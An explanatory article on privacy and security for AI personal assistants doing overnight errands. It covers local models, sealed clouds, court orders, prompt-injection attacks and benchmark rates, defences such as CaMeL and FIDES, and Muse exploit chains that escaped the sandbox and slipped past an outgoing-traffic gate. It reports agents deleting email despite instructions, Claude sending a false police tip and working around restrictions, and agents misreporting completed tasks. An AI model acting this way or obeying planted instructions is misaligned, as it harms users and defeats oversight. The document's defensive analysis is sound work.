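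To keep prompts on their own computer, users need a model small enough to run there. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which can be small enough, on August 10, 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. It has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The original version takes up about 60 GB, according to Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark*. Compression cuts this to about 18 GB but may reduce quality. InfoQ (2026) recommends 24 to 32 GB of memory and a machine such as a Mac with an M4 Max or M5 Max chip, or a PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090 graphics card. Such machines typically cost thousands of dollars.

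Memory speed largely determines how fast the model writes, because the computer has to read nearly all of those 18 GB to produce each token. *Muse-Glimmer-30B (text decoder)* calculates that an M4 Max producing 23.7 tokens a second reads 424 GB every second, out of a maximum of 546 GB. Meta supplies a small helper model to get around this limit. It predicts 16 tokens at a time, and the main model checks them all in one pass.

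The table shows Meta's own measurements, as Notebookcheck reported them, and preliminary figures from AMD. The last column is each speed multiplied by the 28,800 seconds in an eight-hour night.

| Machine | Tokens per second, model alone | Tokens per second, with helper | Output in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with Nvidia RTX 5090 | 74.9 | 233.4 | 2.2 to 6.7 million |
| MacBook with M5 Max | 26.6 | 50.2 | 770,000 to 1.4 million |
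| MacBook with M4 Max | 23.7 | 37.8 | 680,000 to 1.1 million |
| PC with AMD Radeon AI PRO R9700 | not given | up to 53 | up to 1.5 million |
| Mini PC with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | not given | up to 24 | up to 690,000 |

Outside tests broadly support the figures for the model alone. *Muse-Glimmer-30B (text decoder)* measured about 26.7 tokens a second on a desktop Mac with M4 Max, and OpensourceWTF's *Muse Glimmer 30B MLX q4* got 27 to 28 on an M5 Max. The latter also found that the helper more than doubled the speed on repetitive code but added only 4% on varied code. For a single RTX 5090, LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports up to 1,452 tokens a second in total, which would help an assistant that runs several sub-agents at once.

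A good laptop can generate roughly 30 tokens a second, or 864,000 in eight hours. If each of the three overnight errands takes 50 steps and the model writes 500 tokens at each step, the total is 75,000 tokens, which would take about 42 minutes to generate.

Reading may take longer. If every step involves 20,000 tokens of emails and web pages, the model has to read 3 million tokens overnight. Computers read much faster than they write and can reuse work on unchanged text, but the reading could still take a laptop hours. Even so, the errands should be done by morning.

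The quality of the assistant's work is a bigger concern. According to scores listed on Hugging Face, Muse Glimmer completed 65.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a computer, but only 23.5% in τ³-Banking, which simulates customer-service tasks at a bank. A user who runs it at home gains privacy but gets a somewhat less competent assistant.

Running an assistant locally also leaves the other dangers in place. A web page can still contain planted instructions, and Muse Glimmer followed them in 28.4% of the attacks in one test. An attacker who takes over a carelessly installed OpenClaw may reach everything on the computer, including files the user never meant to share with it. Meta's engineers watch for attacks on Muse and repair its flaws, while a user who runs an assistant at home has to install the updates, make the backups and keep the machine on all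 night.

### Splitting the work

A mixed design can avoid the weaknesses of both approaches. The harness, memory and logins stay on a small computer at home, and for each step the harness sends a prompt to a large model in a TEE. The TEE can delete everything after each answer, as WhatsApp's does, so nobody has to seal a permanent VM or decide who holds its keys while the user is asleep. The home computer does not need an expensive graphics card, because the model runs elsewhere.

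*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, describes a prototype that links a local device to a protected Nvidia H100 GPU in the cloud. Protecting the GPU alone is not enough, because the CPU next to it also handles the readable text. The team therefore put both in protected mode and encrypted the data passing between them. They had to write the software themselves because nothing suitable was commercially available.

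Another option is to use a small local model for the sensitive work and an ordinary, unsealed cloud model only when the local one cannot complete a task. The local model can remove names and account numbers before sending anything to the cloud. This protection is weaker because the details of a situation often identify a person without the name, and some questions make no sense without the private details.

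A home harness with a sealed model looks like the best compromise for a user who can keep a computer running. It still sends the full prompt to hardware in a building someone else controls, so the physical attacks on TEEs remain possible. But a provider that uses anonymous routing would not know whose prompt it was handling, unless the prompt contained details that identified the user.

### What courts and police can obtain

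A court can override a provider's promise to delete users' data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train models. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

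The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise and Edu customers or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep what it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered it to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Almost none of the people who wrote those chats had any connection to the case. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

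A court could issue the same kind of order to the provider of an ordinary cloud assistant, making it preserve and hand over the user's chats, along with the assistant's memory, its screenshots and the record of everything it did. The user might have no chance to object, because investigators can sometimes get an order that forbids the provider from telling the user.

A provider that runs the assistant in a sealed cloud has much less data to hand over in response to a legal demand. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a subpoena cannot compel users' queries from such a system, which is right for text the provider never held in readable form. The provider can still hand over account details, payment records, times of use and any encrypted files. If it also controlled a key server, that server would be a target for legal demands too.

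A government might also try to make the provider weaken the software that keeps it from reading users' data. In 2016 the FBI persuaded a court to order Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on an iPhone, then dropped the case after finding another way in. The law on such orders is still unsettled. If users' devices accepted only software versions that the provider had published in a public log, researchers could at least notice a weakened one.

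With a home assistant, police have to go to the user's computer, usually with a search warrant, and the user will normally find out. Disk encryption protects a machine that is switched off, but an assistant that works overnight has to stay on with its files unlocked, so a search at 4 am could find everything readable. American courts have disagreed about whether police can force a suspect to reveal a passcode. In the mixed design, investigators would still have to go to the home computer, because the model's operator keeps nothing readable.

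No design protects records from a court that has power over the user. Someone involved in a divorce or a dispute with an employer may have to hand over the assistant's logs, wherever they are stored. WhatsApp, for example, lets users save reports of what its TEEs processed. These reports are off by default, and turning them on creates a record that a lawyer can ask for.

### What leaks from every design

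Even a perfectly private assistant has to use services that are not private. Investigators who get nothing from the assistant's provider can go to the user's email and calendar companies. If the assistant uses a search engine, the engine receives the search terms.

The clinic, the pump shop and the other parties the assistant deals with can store whatever it sends them, sell it where the law allows, or lose it to a thief. Running the assistant at home can reveal a little more than running it in the cloud, because websites receive the household's internet address instead of the cloud provider's.

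## How can outsiders turn the assistant against its user, and what limits the damage?

Outsiders can plant instructions in something the assistant will read, or exploit an ordinary software flaw in one of its tools. The best models now resist most planted instructions, but none resists all of them, so developers also try to limit what a hijacked assistant can reach. In November 2026 researchers showed they had broken through several of those limits in Meta's Muse.

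### Why prompt injection works

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. The harness adds markers showing which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train the model to give each part a different priority. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model likely to follow those priorities. Its architecture doesn't prevent it from following an instruction that appears in the wrong place, such as a tool's output.

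Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the form entry separately, so the database treats the entry as data whatever it contains. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, because the same process interprets instructions and data.

Legitimate messages also contain instructions. The clinic's email might tell patients to reschedule through a particular web page, and an assistant asked to reschedule would need to follow that instruction. The model has to identify which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers write their text to make it get this wrong.

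### A planted email in the overnight example

Suppose an attacker emails the user a fake notice about a phone bill. At 11:30 pm the assistant searches the inbox for messages about the bill and finds the notice along with the real ones. The notice includes instructions for the assistant to collect some medical and bank emails, described as a step in the billing task. If the model follows them, it sends the harness a request to search for those emails and then another to send them to the attacker. The assistant may still get the phone bill lowered, and the user may see no sign of the theft in the morning.

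The attack needs access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider can write, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For example, an assistant that reads only public web pages has no private data to steal, and one that can't communicate with anyone can't pass on what it finds.

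Unfortunately, lowering the phone bill requires all three, because the assistant has to read the user's bills, look at rival offers on websites it doesn't control, and contact the phone company. Blocking outgoing email wouldn't be enough to prevent leaks, because a request for a web page can also carry data to whoever runs the site.

Some attacks can harm the user without leaking data. A planted instruction could make the assistant accept a worse contract, or save to memory a false preference that affects its purchases for months.

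### The defences and their assumptions

Each of the main defences works only if certain conditions hold.

| Defence | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers expose the model to attacks and reward it for ignoring them | New attacks resemble those used in training |
| Classifiers | A separate model looks for attacks in what the main model reads and writes | An attacker cannot write text that gets past both models |
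| Isolation | The agent's tools run in a container or virtual machine | The browser, operating system and other isolating software have no exploitable flaws |
| Hidden credentials | The agent uses a stand-in for the real password or card number | Attackers cannot reach the store that holds the real one |
| Checks on outgoing traffic | A gate approves or blocks whatever the agent sends | All traffic passes through the gate, and the gate judges it correctly |
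| Tracking where data came from | Software labels each piece of data and restricts its use | Someone has written suitable rules, and the task can be done within them |

Training and classifiers can't guarantee that they will stop an attack, and tests against fixed attacks can overstate how well they work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

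The other defences reduce the damage when the model fails. Hidden credentials protect the password, but not the account it opens. A gate on outgoing traffic can block unknown addresses, but popular services are harder to handle because attackers can have accounts on them too. In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to his Google Drive. Muse sent a download that unpacked to 6.8 GB, including memory files, activity logs and some files of login keys. This was not an attack, since James was exporting files from his own session. But a gate that allows such a transfer must check whose Google Drive is receiving the files and whether the user asked for the transfer.

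### How often attacks succeed

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, compares four large models under attack. One test is a modified version of AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 realistic tasks in settings such as banking, travel booking and office work. The user asks for something harmless while an attacker tries to make the agent do something else, such as transfer money. Meta replaced the benchmark's fixed attack texts with an attacking model that rewrites its text based on the agent's responses, for up to six turns.

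The second test, Search-PI, covers agents that research questions on the web. The agent knows some personal details about a simulated user, and the attacker may try to extract them, alter the answer or waste computing power. In one successful attack, the agent answered a medical history question correctly but added a link to a phishing site. The simple version has 120 pairs of harmless and malicious tasks. In the complex version, the attacker can plant text in several places at once, but there are only 30 pairs, so the figures are less precise.

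The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker had one attempt and when it had five.

| Model | AgentDojo, one / five attempts | Search-PI simple, one / five | Search-PI complex, one / five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 2.3 | 4.0 / 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0 / 4.8 | 5.3 / 21.0 | 30.7 / 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 / 10.5 | 27.1 / 72.8 | 63.3 / 86.7 |
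| Muse Spark | 11.7 / 33.2 | 22.2 / 64.1 | 77.3 / 90.0 |

An assistant's resistance to attack depends heavily on its model. On AgentDojo, a single attack was more than 50 times as likely to succeed against Muse Spark as against Claude Opus 4.6. A model that is generally good at ranking instructions can still be vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best of the four models on IHEval, which tests whether models put higher-priority instructions first, but attacks planted in web text often succeeded against it.

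Claude's 0.2% hijacking rate is still a problem for a product with millions of users. If one email reached a million assistants and the same rate applied, the attacker would hijack 2,000 of them. A mass email would probably succeed less often, because Meta's attacking model could tailor its text to each task and learn from each failure, advantages a mass email lacks. But a real attacker can try again every night.

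These figures describe models from early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. They also leave out the classifiers and the Sentinel (the service that approves what Muse sends out). Meta called the tests a baseline for possible future products, because its chatbot at the time could use few outside services. Muse arrived a little over four months later with far broader access. Sheasha writes that Meta trained the model behind Muse to be aware of prompt injection.

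Models small enough to run at home are easier to hijack than the best large ones. Hugging Face lists results for three of them on Meta's version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 25.6% of the time against Google's Gemma4-31B, 28.4% against Muse Glimmer and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. All three handled ordinary work well, completing more than 90% of the harmless tasks. The list does not give the number of attempts, so an exact comparison with the large models isn't possible. Still, a user who moves the whole assistant home to keep the provider from seeing their data probably becomes more vulnerable to attacks by outsiders. A home harness that sends its questions to a strong model in a sealed cloud avoids much of this problem.

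### CaMeL: keeping planted text away from the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that uses two models. The model that decides what to do never sees material that an outsider could have written, so the design does not depend on the model resisting injected instructions.

With the phone bill, it would work like this:

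1. The planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools. It writes a short program: find the latest bill from the phone company, extract the account number and price, look up rival offers, then send a request to the company's address in the user's contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line requires understanding an email, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. That model has no tools and has to answer in a fixed format, such as a price.
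3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it. These labels are called capabilities. If the program combines two values, the result inherits the labels of both.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, a policy could let the account number go to the phone company and nobody else.
5. If the policy does not allow the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

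Even if the second model follows the planted email's instructions completely, it cannot search for medical records or send a message, because the program contains no step for either. The planning model never reads the email, so the email cannot cause it to add one.

The attacker could make the second model return a false price, though, and the assistant would then use that price to negotiate. CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the flow of private data, but it does not guarantee that the information is true. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, a planted email can still distort the summary.

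Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. (The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.) CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. A drop of seven percentage points is modest for an assistant that holds someone's bank login, and many users would probably accept it if they knew the risks.

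The proof holds only if the interpreter has no exploitable flaws and somebody writes a policy for every tool. Policies that are too loose let data out, and overly strict ones interrupt the user too often. Some information can also escape indirectly. For instance, a request sent to an outside server only when a private value is above $100 reveals something about that value, even though the request doesn't contain it.

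Unlike an assistant that handles a single task, a personal assistant may save a fact from a stranger's email to memory, and the label marking the fact's source then has to stay attached for months. Otherwise the planning model might later treat the attacker's text as though the user had written it.

### Designs that followed CaMeL

CaMeL works poorly on tasks whose next step depends on something the assistant has not read yet. One example is "Do whatever the clinic's email says I need to do", because the planning model has no access to the email.

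*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes a more flexible system called FIDES. FIDES lets the agent plan one step at a time and hides untrusted text from it by default. The agent can choose to read the text, but the system then treats everything that follows as potentially under an outsider's influence and forbids sensitive actions. The agent can also query a separate model whose answer is restricted, for example to yes or no, which leaves little room for an attack. An assistant could therefore read the clinic's email and report what the clinic requires, but might have to wait for the user before acting on it.

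Browsers are harder to protect, because an agent normally looks at the screen after each click to decide where to click next. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, avoided this by having the planning model write out the whole task in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. On OSWorld, a test of general computer use, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. CaMeL lost much less on AgentDojo, where the agent used well-defined tools such as a function for sending email.

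They also found a new attack, which they call branch steering. The attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can change what the page looks like so that the agent takes the wrong branch. In the overnight example, a shop could falsely show the cheaper pump as sold out, and the assistant would follow its plan for that case and buy the more expensive one.

These results suggest that an assistant should use a connector rather than a browser wherever a service offers one. The phone bill and the pump are good candidates for a CaMeL-style plan if the companies provide proper interfaces. If a clinic has only a booking page, the user must choose between weaker protection and an assistant that often fails.

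### The flaws found in Muse

Koebler reports that a sudden rise in reported escapes from virtual machines led Meta to start an emergency security effort on August 27, shortly before it launched Muse on September 8. At least one flaw was related to a weakness in Linux virtualisation software that had become public in July. An anonymous Meta source complained of "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That is one person's account, and Koebler notes that last-minute security work is common before a big launch. Meta fixed these flaws before the launch, and there is no report of anyone using them against customers.

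On September 21, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a zero-day in Muse's Mac app, a flaw its maker had not yet had a chance to fix. According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026), malicious software already running on a user's Mac could redirect what the user dictated to Muse. An attacker could then read the dictation, add instructions, and steal a token that gave access to the user's Muse account and chat history.

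The attack could not break into a Mac by itself, but Wardle said an attacker could trick a user into running the necessary command. It then gave the attacker more access than ordinary malware would, because macOS restricts what one app can take from another, but the user has already granted Muse wide access. Muse accounts also span several devices, so Wardle could use the stolen token to make Muse report the location of his own iPhone. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them by itself.

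Wardle demonstrated all this on his own devices, and The Hacker News reports no attack on other users. He did not tell Meta beforehand, because he wanted users to know the risk and thought publicity would get the flaw fixed faster. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that within a day Meta had removed the hidden setting behind the flaw.

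**Access to the VM (September).** Four days after Wardle's disclosure, The Information, citing an internal Meta document, reported a different flaw that could have let an attacker reach a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, summarises the report. An outside researcher reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme. Meta first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact.

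Meta said that a successful attack typically required the user to click through a warning, and that it had made that warning more prominent, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Neither outlet says whether anyone used the flaw against users, or whether Meta also changed the underlying software. If the warning was the main repair, it is a weak one, because it depends on the user reading it and understanding the danger.

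**November: the NebuSec chain.** The most revealing case came on November 20, when the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could take over a user's Muse machine. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, describes three flaws that the researchers combined:

- A flaw in Muse's built-in browser let the page run code inside the runtime cell (the walled-off part of the machine where the agent works). The attack happened when Muse turned the page into a PDF.
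- The Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests, so the researchers could send conversations and memories to their own server without triggering an approval prompt.
- A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let them leave the cell and take control of the whole virtual machine. This exposed the user's files, the stored credentials and the Sentinel itself.

The first two flaws were enough to steal the chats and memories. The researchers could also alter both, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). They did not reach other users' machines or the underlying server.

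NebuSec says it told Meta about the flaws and that Meta fixed them all before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this. Cornelißen writes that NebuSec reports no effect on real users. The Hacker News more cautiously describes a laboratory demonstration and notes that NebuSec's account leaves open whether anybody's data was accessed before the repairs. The demonstration itself hurt no one, but nobody outside Meta can rule out an earlier attack by someone else.

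NebuSec also says that each of Muse's controls worked as designed. That is generous, because the gate misclassified the traffic it was supposed to stop. The outermost barrier did work and kept the damage within one user's machine, but that machine holds nearly all of that user's data.

The attack exploited flaws in ordinary software, so it would have worked even if the model resisted every planted instruction. Encrypting the VM to keep Meta from reading it would not have stopped the attack either, because the researchers were working inside the VM, where the data has to be readable. An attacker who had taken control of the computer enforcing CaMeL's rules could bypass them.

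Cornelißen draws three practical lessons. Every tool that opens outside files or pages needs security updates as promptly as a normal browser does, even if it only does a minor job such as making PDFs. The check on outgoing traffic is harder to bypass if it runs outside the machine it guards. Stored credentials should expire quickly, grant few permissions and cover only the accounts the agent needs. In the overnight example, a login that worked only for the clinic's booking page and only until morning would be much less useful to a thief than a permanent one.

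### What bug bounties can catch

Meta ran a private bug bounty before Muse's launch and opened it to everyone at launch. The top reward is for escaping the virtual machine, and Koebler reports that Meta's highest risk category covers attacks that reach its internal systems and users beyond Muse. NebuSec's attack chain did not get that far.

Researchers have already used the programme to report at least one serious flaw, the one that exposed users' virtual machines. But the programme works only when the person who finds a flaw prefers the reward to the alternatives. Wardle preferred publicity, and a criminal with a working attack on thousands of mailboxes and payment accounts might expect to earn more from it than Meta would pay for a report.

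## How can a user limit what the assistant does overnight?

Before going to bed, a user can set limits that the harness, the bank and the connected services enforce overnight. Approval prompts aren't enough on their own, because a sleeping user can't answer them and people who are awake soon stop reading them.

### Why approval prompts wear out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they gave each one. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic saw signs of fatigue within weeks of the launch. These users were mostly developers who could tell what a command would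 do, which most people who use a personal assistant could not.

Anthropic first cut the number of permission prompts by 84% by putting the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area where it could read files and change those in its working folder without asking, but had no network access by default. The company later added an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether to allow each command. The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore treats it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

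Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often when it went off course, an approach that only works if someone is watching.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. It started clearing her inbox anyway, according to her posts on X from February 2026. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue thought the inbox was so large that the software had condensed the earlier conversation to make room and had dropped her instruction to wait. Axios reported that the agent deleted files from her Mac, but Yue's posts describe the loss as email.

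This is one person's account, but it suggests that any rule kept only as text in the model's input, as Yue's was, can be lost when that input is condensed. If the harness had withheld the tool for deleting messages, the restriction would have held even if the rule had been lost.

A written list of forbidden actions can also leave something out. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had forbidden Claude to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or send anything destructive,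 but had not banned submitting forms.

That tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a website had restricted to paying users or holders of an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

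These cases came from Anthropic's tests and internal use, so they do not show how often a consumer assistant would do the same. But an assistant trying to lower a phone bill will meet many restrictions, such as a login page that asks for a code or an offer reserved for new customers. Anthropic warns that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

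An assistant with memory can also wrongly use earlier conversations as grounds to question or change what a user now wants. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of this. One assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. Similarly, an assistant that remembers a user's years of loyalty to one phone company might give too little weight to tonight's instruction to consider other companies.

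### How small risks add up

Nobody has measured the error rate for a night of ordinary errands, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful error, and the errors are independent. If the three errands take 200 actions, the chance that none of them causes a harmful error is 0.999^200, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one.

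If only 10 of the 200 actions cannot be undone, the chance of an irreversible error in one night is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Many people would use the assistant every night, so the table extends the example to a year. It also shows the effect of a check that catches 83% of errors, the rate Anthropic gives for overeager actions in auto mode.

| Irreversible actions per night | Check before each one | Chance of an irreversible error in one night | In one year |
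|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 1% | 97% |
| 10 | Catches 83% of errors | 0.17% | 46% |
| 1 | None | 0.1% | 31% |
| 1 | Catches 83% of errors | 0.017% | 6% |

In this example, cutting the irreversible actions from 10 to one helps more than adding the check, and doing both helps most.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If an assistant has saved the wrong home address, it will give that address to every shop. With the same average error rate, clustered errors would affect fewer nights but do more damage on each.

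### Limiting access by service, action and time

When a user connects an inbox, the email company can enforce limits on what the assistant does with it. The user signs in on the company's own page and chooses what to allow, such as reading messages. The company then issues an access token, a string of characters that permits only those actions. If the assistant tries to send a message with a read-only token, the email company refuses, whatever the model has written. Such tokens often expire after about an hour, and the harness then has to request a new one. The user can revoke the assistant's access at any time without changing the password.

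These limits are only as precise as the service allows. Google, for example, has long combined permission to write Gmail drafts with permission to send them, so a user who wants the assistant only to write drafts has to rely on the harness to withhold the sending tool. A website with an ordinary login has no permission levels, so an assistant with the clinic password can do everything the user can do there, including cancel the appointment. In that case, a separate gate such as Muse's Sentinel has to check each action.

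Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, applies similar limits to files. A user can let it read the files in a folder, read and change them, or read and change but not delete them. The last setting allows much useful work but prevents the kind of loss that Axios describes. Cowork also keeps the user's real credentials outside its virtual machine and gives the machine a token for a single session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's login.

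Permission to contact a service can cover more than the user expects. Cowork needed to reach Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed all traffic to them. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a planted file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through the same address. Anthropic now thinks of each approved address as granting access to every function available there. An overnight permission should therefore name the action as well as the service.

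The overnight permission should also end in the morning. If a task stalls at 2 am and the assistant resumes it at noon, the user may have forgotten the permission or changed plans.

### Limiting what it can spend

An $80 limit in the instructions works only if the model interprets it correctly. If the limit is set on the card, the bank or card service refuses any larger charge. Some card services let customers create a single-use number with its own maximum. In the overnight example, the $74 pump and $9 delivery come to $83, so the charge would be refused and the user would find out in the morning that the limit was too low. A thief who stole the number after the purchase could not use it. But the limit doesn't prevent the assistant from buying a pump that doesn't fit the dishwasher, and if a shop charges for an order in two parts, the card service may refuse the second payment.

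ChatGPT Wallet does not yet let a dot buy anything while its user sleeps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The card network issues the substitute card number only after that approval. The dot therefore has to find the pump before the user goes to bed or wait until morning to buy it. Even after approval, the shop's fraud system may wrongly flag the order as suspicious and cancel it.

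OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category or a time period, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Muse permissions can already be that narrow, but Muse still asks the user about more sensitive actions, which might include an $80 purchase.

A signed payment mandate would let other companies verify an advance approval. Google published a design for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In simplified form, an overnight purchase would work like this:

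1. At 11 pm the user's phone shows the terms: one pump for a particular dishwasher, at most $80 including delivery, bought before 7 am. The user confirms with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the terms with a key that the assistant cannot use.
2. The assistant finds a pump. The shop signs a list of the items with the final price.
3. The assistant submits both documents. Software at the shop or payment company checks the signatures and compares the price and time with the user's terms.
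4. If everything matches, the payment goes through, and the companies keep the documents as evidence.

If the assistant changed $80 to $800, the signature would no longer match. The software can compare prices and times exactly, but the model may still have to judge what counts as "a pump that fits". The method also works only at shops that support it.

### Holding drafts and undoing changes

The assistant can write messages overnight and leave them for the user to send. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Respondents often wanted a similar division of work, with the agent doing much of the task and a person keeping oversight or the final decision. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than tasks involving physical or mental health.

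The survey recorded what people wanted, but an experiment by Yang suggests that some would not check the drafts carefully. In one version, the AI was asked for a cancellation letter but wrote one that only suspended the arrangement. Of the participants who received this letter, 75% sent it. Some of them may have come to prefer suspension, but 11 said they still intended to cancel. When the AI openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched the instruction.

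A morning summary should begin with what each draft would do and how that differs from the request, for example: "This letter suspends the contract. You asked to cancel it." Keeping the number of drafts small also helps, because reviewing 30 drafts would be as tiring as answering 30 prompts.

A delay gives the user time to stop an action. Email programs commonly allow a few seconds to take back a message, but an overnight delay has to last until the user has had time to read the message. A note confirming a delivery time could go out at 9 am unless the user objects. Accepting a two-year contract should require the user's explicit approval, because a user who oversleeps would miss the chance to object.

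The harness can make many changes to the user's own data reversible, for example by saving a copy of a file before editing it and moving email to the trash instead of erasing it. Whether a purchase can be reversed depends on the law and the shop. Buyers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. US federal law has no such general right for online orders, so the assistant should check the returns policy before it buys the pump.

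The order of the steps can also remove a risk. If the assistant books next week's appointment before canceling Thursday's, a failure halfway through leaves the user with two appointments instead of none.

### Stopping the assistant and checking its work

Yue's experience shows why a stop control has to work from another device and without relying on the model. A "stop" message is only more text for the model to interpret. A proper control would make the harness block all further actions and revoke the assistant's access tokens. It could not cancel an order the shop had already received.

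Because the user is asleep, the harness should also stop automatically, for example after a maximum number of actions or several refusals in a row. Repeated refusals are a useful warning sign because an assistant looking for a way around a restriction will often produce them.

In the morning, the user needs a record made by the harness, because the model's own report is not enough. Liu's agents often claimed to have cancelled a service when they had not. For each action, the harness can record the time, the tool, the exact data sent and the reply. To make tampering visible, it can include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash in the next. It should also immediately send a copy of each entry to another device, because an attacker who controls the whole machine, as the NebuSec researchers did with a Muse machine, could rewrite a log stored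 only there.

The record should also distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's. If both use the same login, the phone company's history may show only that the customer accepted an offer. OpenAI uses separate agent identities, among other measures, to run its own persistent agents. Anthropic is still considering whether an agent should have its own identity, inherit the user's permissions or combine the two.

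A complete record is useful only if somebody reads it. The false murder tip was in Anthropic's test logs from July 18, but the company did not find it until September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). A harmful action can also look normal in a log. Anthropic notes that after a successful prompt injection, the log may show only an authorised request that worked. A short list of payments, sent messages, cancelled bookings and changed permissions would be easier for a user to check than a log of 200 entries.

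### Rules for the overnight example

With these tools, the user could set the following rules before going to bed:

1. The permissions cover only these three jobs and last from 11 pm to 7 am. The harness refuses any action they do not allow.
2. The assistant may search the inbox for messages from the phone company, the clinic and past pump orders, and may write drafts. It may not send or delete email.
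3. It may read the calendar for the next two weeks and change the entry for this appointment.
4. It may place one order, using a single-use card with an $80 limit.
5. It may not open accounts, start subscriptions or change passwords.
6. If a website refuses access, asks for a code or an extra fee, or requires something these rules do not mention, the assistant stops that job, records the problem and moves on to the next.
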